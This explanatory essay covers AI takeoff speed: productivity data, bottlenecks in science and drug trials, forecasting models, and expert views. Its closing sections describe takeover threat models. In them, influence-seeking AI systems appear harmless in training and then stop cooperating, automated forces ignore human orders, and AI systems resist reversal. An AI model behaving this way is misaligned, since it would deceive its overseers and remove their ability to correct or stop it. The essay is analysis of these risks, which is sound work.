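### Growth compared with the 19% test

US businesses outside farming increased their output at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, with no increase in hours worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest productivity growth since 2020. But the figure is noisy, and the Bureau had put it at 3.6% in early November (Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026)) before revising it on 8 December.

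American productivity rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, compared with an average of 2.2% since 1947 and 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a poor decade to about its normal pace. AI may have helped, but the figures don't separate its effect from other causes, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

US output has grown by 2.7% a year since late 2019, a rate at which it would double in 26 years. Even at the 4.9% rate of businesses' best recent quarter, doubling would take more than 14 years, while Christiano's test requires a doubling in four. His test is about world output, but the United States has many of the leading AI companies and much of the investment, so an acceleration would probably be visible there early.

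These figures show that a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition has not started. They are very little evidence about whether a fast one is coming, since Yudkowsky expects growth to look ordinary until the end. But they do leave less time for a four-year doubling to finish before output starts doubling every year. If growth jumped to 19% tomorrow and stayed there, the first four-year doubling would finish at the end of 2030. Someone who expects output to be doubling every year before then should probably expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, however gradual the progress in AI has looked.

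The growth rate could also change quickly, since going from 2.7% to 19% takes fewer than three doublings. But those doublings would need a cause, and the one most often proposed is that AI will speed up science and engineering.

### More ideas than scientists can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. It also analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of specialised scientific models. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

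The seven hours saved are about 16% of a 45-hour week. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced.

About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, toward stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Backlogs of untested hypotheses had grown in 41% of cases and shrunk in about 25%. The researchers recruited through online panels, so the sample may contain too many frequent AI users. The survey also relies on scientists' own estimates. Google sells AI and so has an interest in the results, but growing backlogs are not an especially flattering result for the company.

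A backlog grows whenever ideas arrive faster than scientists can test them, even if science hasn't slowed down. It could even help if scientists use AI to choose better ideas to test. If a laboratory can run 20 experiments a year and one idea in ten works, it makes two discoveries. If better choices raise the success rate to one in four, it makes five with the same equipment. In an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu is optimistic about AI ranking hypotheses like this, but says the study didn't measure how good the ideas in the backlog were. About half the scientists also said AI pushed them toward safer projects, which would make more of their experiments succeed without making the discoveries more important.

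AI can help some fields much more than others. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, and a computer scientist can often test an idea entirely on a computer. A biologist who uses a model to predict a protein's function still has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields "can close the entire loop in silico", although they still need compute and good data.

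*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics, found a similar imbalance. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is unsurprising since they had signed up for the product. Faster reading and writing will speed up discovery much less if experiments are the bottleneck.

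### What AI can shorten in a drug trial

Developing a medicine involves both kinds of work. Researchers choose a target in the body, design a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in cells and animals. They then run three phases of trials in people: a small one mainly for safety, a larger one to find a dose and see whether the drug seems to work, and a still larger one to compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Regulators then review the results.

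The times below are invented, but the proportions are realistic enough to show how a large speed-up in one step affects the whole.

| Step | Without AI | With a lot of help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 4 years | 6 months |
| Tests in cells and animals | 18 months | 1 year |
| First trial (safety) | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second trial (dose and early signs of benefit) | 2 years | 18 months |
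| Third trial (comparison with other treatment) | 3 years | 2.5 years |
| Review by regulators | 1 year | 6 months |
| **Total** | **12.5 years** | **7 years** |

In this example, design becomes eight times as fast, but the whole project becomes less than twice as fast. AI saves some time in the later trials by finding suitable patients, writing documents and analysing results, but it can't shorten the time patients have to take the drug. If doctors want to know whether a drug slows a lung disease over a year, every patient has to take it for a year. If one patient in 1,000 has a dangerous reaction, about 3,000 people have to take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

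Better predictions could still make trials far more productive. If AI raised the share of drugs that pass all their trials from one in ten to one in three, the same number of trials would produce more than three times as many medicines. Each medicine would still take years, which matters if researchers need the result of one trial before designing the next.

Companies could shorten trials by measuring an early sign of the disease, such as a substance in the blood, instead of waiting for the final outcome. But someone first has to show that the early sign predicts the outcome, and that usually takes long trials too. Part of the delay also depends on how much risk governments choose to accept, which they can change.

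### People and organisations as the bottleneck

This example is central to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026). They think people who expect superintelligence to quickly cure nearly all diseases overlook clinical trials. They also criticise those who point to the trials but don't go on to ask whether testing can be made faster, for example by doing more of it in simulation or reorganising how regulators work.

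More generally, they call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do. An insurer that buys a better model still has to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff, satisfy its regulator and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and an even better model next year would do little of this work.

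Narayanan and Kapoor published an earlier version of this position, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but spread through ordinary institutions, and objected to treating it as something like a separate species. The 2026 essay keeps the argument about slow adoption but puts more weight on how much institutions will have to change and on making society resilient to harm. It also takes recursive self-improvement seriously enough to propose regular tests for it.

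AI has improved very fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these and long, messy tasks where nobody can. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If that gap lasts, it would slow AI research as well as everything else. But they tested particular models, and those models are improving quickly.

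The business data so far fit the view that companies will adopt AI slowly, but they all come from AI that people have to fit into their existing work. If AI could run most of a company by itself, someone could start a new insurer around it instead of waiting for an old one to reorganise. The new insurer would still need a licence, customers and capital, so adoption wouldn't be instant, but it would avoid many of the delays that slow today's firms.

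Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI assume slow real-world change of this kind without saying so. She adds that those with the shortest timelines often mean a milder kind of AGI, so their takeoff looks longer than it would under a stricter definition. Some of them expect AGI only to keep rich countries growing at about 2% a year, or to add half a percentage point.

AI researchers also forecast a long gap between what AI can do and its effect on work. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Employers seem unlikely to need 69 years to adopt machines that do every job better, so some of the gap probably comes from how the survey worded its questions. Rewording even a single definition can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

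Kapoor and colleagues state the assumption openly, as their main thesis. Cotra's yardstick is still a problem for them, because it assumes that AI does *all* the intellectual work, including planning trials, designing laboratory robots and advising regulators. They have good evidence that these steps are slow when people do them, but if AI did them, only the work that nobody can do by thinking would remain slow.

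### A formal limit on what intelligence can add

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tries to calculate that remainder. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, imagines a scientist choosing which hypothesis to test next. A fraction *r* of the available hypotheses would lead to progress. With probability β the scientist sees which one is best and tests it, and otherwise picks at random. The chance that a given test is productive is therefore

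β + (1 − β)*r*.

In this model, β represents intelligence. It affects which hypothesis a scientist tests, but not how long the test takes. A more intelligent scientist is faster by the ratio of the two scientists' chances. The table compares a perfect chooser (β = 1) with an ordinary one (β = 0.1).

| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Advantage of the perfect chooser |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
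| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times |
| Close to zero | nearly 10 times |

The advantage cannot exceed the ratio of the two values of β, which is ten here, because the ordinary scientist still recognises the best hypothesis a tenth of the time, however rare good ones become.

Luuk then ran simulations in which discoveries depended on earlier ones. The perfect chooser finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took 1 unit, as it might in software, and in 902 units when each test took 100. Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for fast takeoff. Intelligence adds little on easy problems, because even a poor chooser soon succeeds. It helps a lot on hard problems, but each test in the physical world still takes time.

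Mandatory approvals reduce the advantage further. Suppose an ordinary scientist needs 90 days of testing and a brilliant one needs 10, a ninefold difference. If both also have to wait 10 days for permission, the totals are 100 days and 20 days, only a fivefold difference. In one of Luuk's digital scenarios, adding such delays cut the advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

The model makes an important point clearly, but its figure of ten comes from choosing β = 0.1, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. At 0.01, the ceiling would be 100. Even a tenfold gain would be enormous if it held across physical technology, since by Cotra's measure it would mean ten years of progress in each calendar year. Luuk argues against a takeoff that takes between minutes and a couple of weeks, and calls anything lasting months or years slow. Many people who worry about fast takeoff would also be alarmed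 by one that took a few months.

The assumption that each test settles one hypothesis is also too strict. If exactly one of 1,000 possible explanations is right, checking them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If each experiment instead rules out half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough. Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so neatly, but designing more informative ones is a large part of what good scientists do, and more intelligent AI should be better at it. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and by combining earlier results in new ways.

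Luuk argues that reasoning couldn't replace experiments because even very good theories need confirmation. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012, in an experiment that needed a huge machine. That is a fair example for particle physics, but an engineer who wants a better battery only needs one that works, without that kind of certainty about every step.

### Simulation and robots

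Simulation can replace physical tests where it is accurate enough. Engineers can already reject many bad designs on a computer before building anything. In biology, the main obstacle is data. A program can learn to predict a protein's shape because laboratories spent decades determining the shapes of other proteins, but there is far less data on how new drugs affect whole animals. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that larger or more complex experiments need larger or more complex models to simulate them, and that the training data are hard to find.

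Robots could collect more of that data. Zou says automated laboratories can so far do only a limited range of work, mostly in chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder. The laboratories can also be extremely expensive. Better AI and cheaper robots should ease these limits of 2026 equipment, but the robots have to be built first.

Robots speed up research less when more of the experiments depend on earlier results. Suppose a research programme needs 100 experiments that take a month each. Running them on one laboratory bench would take more than eight years. With 100 robotic benches, the programme takes one month if the experiments are independent, and ten months if they come in ten stages of ten, with each stage depending on the last. If every experiment depends on the one before, the programme still takes more than eight years, and only better reasoning about which experiments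 to skip can shorten it.

None of this slows AI research much, where most experiments run on computers and the main constraint is chip supply. Luuk accepts that purely digital fields are an exception to the argument. A software intelligence explosion could therefore finish before the physical limits matter much. Those limits would then determine how long the physical world took to catch up, but they would offer much less protection against anything the resulting AI could do with existing technology or through computers alone.

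## Forecasts and scenarios

Forecasters usually turn evidence about takeoff into dates by extending a trend. They pick something measurable, such as the length of the programming tasks AI can finish, estimate how fast it is growing, and decide what level would count as a milestone. The last step is often the hardest, because nobody has yet seen an AI that meets the milestone.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes the inputs to its model and explains why its views change, so outsiders can see which assumptions produce which forecast dates.

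### The AI Futures Model

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and earlier posts from the group define three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
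- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A company could have an Automated Coder and still employ thousands of engineers, as long as losing them would hurt the company less than losing the AI. Some people would already call a Top-Expert-Dominating AI superintelligent, so the model's forecast of the time between Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI is roughly its forecast of takeoff speed.

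The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines gains in computing power and algorithms. To forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, the authors have to estimate how much effective compute it needs. They first inferred this from METR's time horizons, which measure the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this method serviceable but see huge weaknesses in it. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

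In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July review, podcast host Rob Wiblin gives more reasons for caution about METR's graph. The tasks have unusually clear instructions, and the people METR times are new to the code. Someone who knew the code well might need only a tenth as long in some cases. When AI succeeds at half of a set of tasks, it tends to fail every time on about a third of the set, so a company would still need people even if it gave the AI extra attempts.

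In August the authors added two other ways of estimating the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer uplift. In a simple version of the calculation, they subtract one from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

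The next table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift in August 2026 was 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift in August 2026 was 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

These alternatives all come from the August post. An uplift of 4 is the average in an Anthropic staff survey, and 1.2 is the higher of the two results from METR's second trial with developers. The dates differ by only 20 months because halving today's remainder delays the date by one doubling time. Whether the exponential trend continues matters more than where it starts.

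The three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But all three estimate only when AI will automate coding, so they don't test the model's assumptions about what happens afterwards.

### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, all during 2027. Many forecasters then moved their predictions later. Wiblin recalls that by October reasoning models seemed to generalise less than people had hoped, agents were too unreliable to use, and GPT-5 had disappointed the public even though it was in line with the trend.

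*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to take longer, before counting any help from AI, because growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers would slow.

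The group's median forecasts for the Automated Coder then moved earlier twice in 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April change came mainly from time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used METR's revised data and added newly tested models, which kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

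In August the authors described their forecasts as only slightly shorter but better supported, because of the two new methods. They had also rechecked *AI 2027* and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace it described. Their model, which had let software improvements take effect immediately, now included the training run needed to apply them. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, although the forecasts had shortened. Ord emphasises this training delay in his model of improvement in rounds.

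These forecasts also have very wide ranges. In August Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. All the forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

METR's report on Anthropic caused a much larger change in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. By that measure, events were five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development much. Lifland's median for a milestone more advanced than the Automated Coder is now at least two years earlier than his August median for the Automated Coder.

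They used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the Epoch index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
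| Use a simple model by Davidson that assumes a software intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The February date is the least convincing. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November, so keeping only the matching runs means relying on a small and extreme fraction of them. That is reasonable if the model is sound and progress is near the fast end of its range. But the surprise may mean that the model is wrong, in which case the runs that match November's figure could still be a poor guide to 2027. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a lower estimate for May, the forecast moved later.

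### Judgement that is hard to check

The simplest way to see where forecasters disagree is to change one of the model's assumptions. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, does this for research judgement, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Model treats it as one skill, and this variant divides it into two:

- "Transfer" is how much of a gain in a small experiment survives when a company applies it at full scale.
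- "Validity" is how well the scores that researchers measure reflect what they really want, such as a model that is more useful.

A company can check whether a small experiment's result transfers to a larger one by running the larger one, so AI gets frequent feedback to learn from. Checking whether a score measures what it is meant to measure can take months of real use, and an AI can learn to raise the score without improving anything else.

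Both models measure judgement in standard deviations. Someone three standard deviations above the average researcher has better judgement than about 99.9% of researchers. In the AI Futures Model, AI gains three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for transfer but assumes only half a standard deviation for validity. Gaining three standard deviations in validity would therefore take six years of progress at the 2025 pace instead of one, though fewer than six calendar years if progress speeds up.

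In the variant, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029 if validity improves slowly. If both skills improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027, close to the original model's date of July 2027. Slowing gains in validity to a sixth of the faster rate therefore roughly quadruples the wait after November 2026, from seven months to 27.

People can accept the same figures on compute and on AI's current abilities and still disagree by almost two years. They differ over how quickly AI will get better at work that nobody can grade promptly, a rate nobody has measured. Even the slower case is very fast. Someone who expects superintelligence around 2040 has to believe that something else will delay it, or that AI's judgement in such work will hardly improve.

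Tom Reed, whom ronbodkin cites, argues that, outside programming, companies will get most of the data they need for superintelligence only by deploying AI throughout the economy. If he is right, weaker AI has to spread widely before much stronger AI can exist, and takeoff will be slow.

### Patel and Christiano

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to stress how badly AI learns on the job. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. METR's findings were one reason. He also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

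The main reason was mathematics, where AI had recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI has done much better at proving things than at asking deep new questions. He thinks this weakness matters less for AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training method works. AI could therefore make a lot of progress by persistently searching for and combining known ideas. He gives the example of the transformer, which a friend of his at an AI company believes researchers could have invented two years earlier from ideas they already had.

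The comparison is persuasive for improvements that a company can test with little compute. It is weaker where each test needs a large training run, since an AI working on mathematics can try thousands of proofs without waiting for more chips. Patel hasn't entirely abandoned his earlier view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still calls it naive to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work.

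Christiano's warning got more attention because he had long been the best-known defender of slow takeoff. In the first of three public lectures he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He saw meaningful risk within six to twelve months, but said much of it lay further out.

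A week later, Christiano gave more numbers in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said of the risk of AI takeover over the next year that "we are looking more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, makes this sound more precise than it was. He put the risk at significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead, and saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these numbers imply that he sees a more than 30% chance of takeover within the year if superintelligence arrives. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

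His reasons overlap with Patel's. Constantin reports that he pointed to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. According to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026), he asked in his second lecture what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on compute, but said it also attracts far more money and attention.

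Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks Christiano could have described much the same dangers in 2016, apart from the dates. Christiano had always given a fast takeoff a substantial chance, and even his slow takeoff ended very quickly. But he had expected several years of extraordinary economic growth first, and that growth hasn't happened, so superintelligence by late 2027 would probably mean a fast takeoff by his own test.

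### The case for later dates

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR measured how fast AI is getting better at AI research, whereas many people who forecast later dates doubt the next step, from a superhuman researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. That step may need data from medicine, business or law that no AI company has. METR's report has no evidence on this, so it shouldn't change the minds of people who doubt that step.

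Tadepalli also thinks people give AI too much credit for the acceleration at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In a model he borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, growing experiment compute at twice its usual rate would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

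Tadepalli then tests employees' reports that AI makes them many times faster. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times for the individual researcher and 1.10–1.12 times for overall progress.

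That figure is probably too low because the question leaves out the contribution of GPT-5.2, which was already useful. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. Multiplying his two estimates for overall progress gives an acceleration of about 1.4 times, which is well below METR's central estimate but among the values that METR said would not surprise it.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that software improvements can keep driving further improvements with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo, he gives a software intelligence explosion a 10–20% chance within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the probability of an explosion above 50%. He expects automated researchers to remove today's weaknesses, including how much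 data AI needs to learn. Both agree that even Erdil's probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes the trends behind these forecasts more directly, comparing them with data on real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, METR's extended trend predicts tasks 33 times as long as those AI actually completes at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

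Some of this gap may come from differences in whose work is timed. If OpenAI estimates how long a task would take its own staff, while METR times people who have never seen the code, the same task could take up to ten times as long on METR's scale. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would reduce the ratio from 33 to about three. It wouldn't explain why the gap is growing, so the growth is better evidence than the gap's size for Naam's view that AI is improving more slowly at messy work than at tidy tests.

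Recent forecasts of fast AI progress have been more accurate than forecasts of slow progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and those who had slightly overestimated it were mainly leaders of AI companies. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions of a slowdown. But the period ended before any company had fully automated its research, so it provides little evidence about whether progress would then explode.

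### How much of the evidence is shared

The forecasts of November 2026 are much less independent than their number suggests. AI Futures called METR's report its biggest single source, and Patel and Christiano both cite the same report. ronbodkin's model is a modified version of the AI Futures model. In his essay, Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for helping him research and write it.

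Suppose a piece of evidence should double the odds that AI research will be automated in 2027. If three forecasters each find an independent piece of evidence this strong, the odds should be multiplied by eight, but if all three rely on the same report, the odds should only double. And if they all rely on METR's estimate and it turns out to be too high, their forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction.

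In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that many people were reacting belatedly to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He thinks the move toward earlier dates is right but worries that some have taken it too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on METR. OpenAI publishes its own figures on research tasks, and anyone can see the mathematical results. Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind's return to the frontier points the other way, because it is hard to explain if better internal models were giving OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive advantage. The mathematical results are the most impressive of this evidence, but computers can check proofs, so they are the least informative about the work on which the forecasters disagree. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People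 Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will then rapidly transform the world. Almost all the new evidence in November was about the first claim.

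## How a gradual transition could still go wrong

If the forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 are wrong and takeoff is slow, people will have more time to prepare. A slow takeoff would probably be safer, but several researchers have described ways people could still lose control without any AI making a sudden bid for power.

### What extra time offers and what it adds

A slow takeoff gives people more warning and more chances to correct mistakes. Developers can also test each system before they build a slightly stronger one.

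Slow progress also adds dangers. AI becomes profitable and militarily useful long before it is superhuman, so more companies and states have reasons to race. Criminals have more years to misuse it. People come to rely on it without checking its work, just as hardly anyone checks a calculator's sums by hand. If a calculator occasionally gave a slightly wrong answer, most users wouldn't notice. Each year without a disaster also makes warnings sound more alarmist, whether or not the danger has fallen.

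Whether extra time helps depends on how people use it. Suppose that partly controlled AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe each year. Over twenty years, that adds up to a 33% risk. If people learn enough to cut the yearly risk by a fifth every year, the total stays below 10% however long the transition lasts. (A takeoff squeezed into two years would presumably have a much higher yearly risk, so this isn't an argument for hurrying.)

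### Domination and erosion

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann describes two ways the transition could fail. In domination, one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. The actor could be an AI system with bad goals or a group of people using AI. In competitive erosion, nobody gets that far ahead, but competition gradually wears away whatever doesn't help anyone compete, including human control, leaving nobody able to steer. Ammann expects gradual progress and several leading companies for at least a few more years, and takes both dangers seriously.

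Measures against reckless competition can make domination by one group more likely, and vice versa. Suppose ten AI companies are cutting back on safety tests to keep up with each other. Their government could merge them into a single national project. This would end the domestic race and, unless foreign rivals were close behind, let the project test its systems for as long as it needed. But whoever ran the project would control the country's only advanced AI, and nobody else would have systems strong enough to resist them. To prevent that, the government could publish the models for anyone to use. This would make domination harder, but it would also create thousands of new competitors, and those who took time to be careful could lose to those who didn't.

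Ammann proposes making it much easier for people and AI systems to reach and enforce agreements. Her two terms are useful even for someone who doubts this proposal, because a plan that looks good against one danger may look terrible against the other.

### Christiano's two endings

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes how people could lose control without a sudden takeover. He begins by observing that AI is best at goals people can measure quickly. AI can learn by trial and error which messages persuade people to vote for a candidate, but trial and error is much less useful for helping voters work out which candidate would make society better.

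Stronger AI would widen the gap between what is measured and what people want. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might prevent crimes, or it might discourage people from reporting them. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the system got more complicated, they would need AI to find and fix the problems too, and that AI would also be working toward something measurable. Christiano calls this ending "going out with a whimper". People would get richer for some time, so they might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

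Christiano's other ending, the "bang", starts with AI systems that seek influence. Such a system has good reason to do well in training, because doing well gets it used. Developers therefore can't easily distinguish it from a system that just does its job, and if they reward systems for seeming harmless, they may select the ones that are best at seeming harmless. These systems would behave well for as long as people could recover from a widespread failure of automation. During a war or a serious cyberattack, people might lose that ability, and the systems would then have little reason to keep cooperating. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order one day and their automated forces ignore it.

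This account casts doubt on one of the main advantages of a slow takeoff. Christiano points out that if companies are good at fixing small failures, people may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to act. He still thinks faster progress makes all these problems worse, but says he is scared even if there are several years.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he explained that people might not be able to change course because, once AI systems are doing almost everything, nearly all the actors with any power to reverse the change would be AI systems that don't want to.

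### Critch's production web

Christiano's endings depend on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, puts more of the blame on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch imagines software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with each other, because they make deals faster than people can. Within a few years, they can mine, build and manufacture without human workers. They sell people excellent products very cheaply, so it is hard to argue in court that they are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are harmful, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water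 and oxygen.

Critch tells three versions of the story. AI replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In the third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to relax theirs too or lose importance. All three end the same way because the pressure to produce more doesn't depend on who does what. Fixing or closing one company would therefore achieve little, since another would take its place.

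An automated company could be just as efficient and still serve its shareholders, who presumably want breathable air. Critch's companies have goals that nobody fully understands, which would explain why they don't serve their shareholders. But the outcome could be bad even if every company served its owners perfectly. Suppose that 1,000 companies can each earn $1 million from a process that does $5 million of damage, spread evenly over the owners of all of them. Each company's owners bear only $5,000 of the damage that their own company does, so every company goes ahead. Each group of owners then gains $1 million from its own company and loses $5 million from the combined damage.

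Governments exist partly to prevent this kind of result, and they have often limited pollution. Critch's story therefore depends heavily on whether governments would still act in people's interests in an automated economy.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. People influence these systems explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply because the systems would stop working without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

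| System | Why it has needed people | What could change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and spend their wages | AI does the work, and money stops flowing mainly to workers |
| State | People pay taxes, staff offices and serve as police and soldiers | AI profits supply the taxes, and automated forces don't refuse orders |
| Culture | Ideas spread only through people, so very harmful ones tend to die out with the groups that adopt them | AI can create and spread ideas whatever they do to people |

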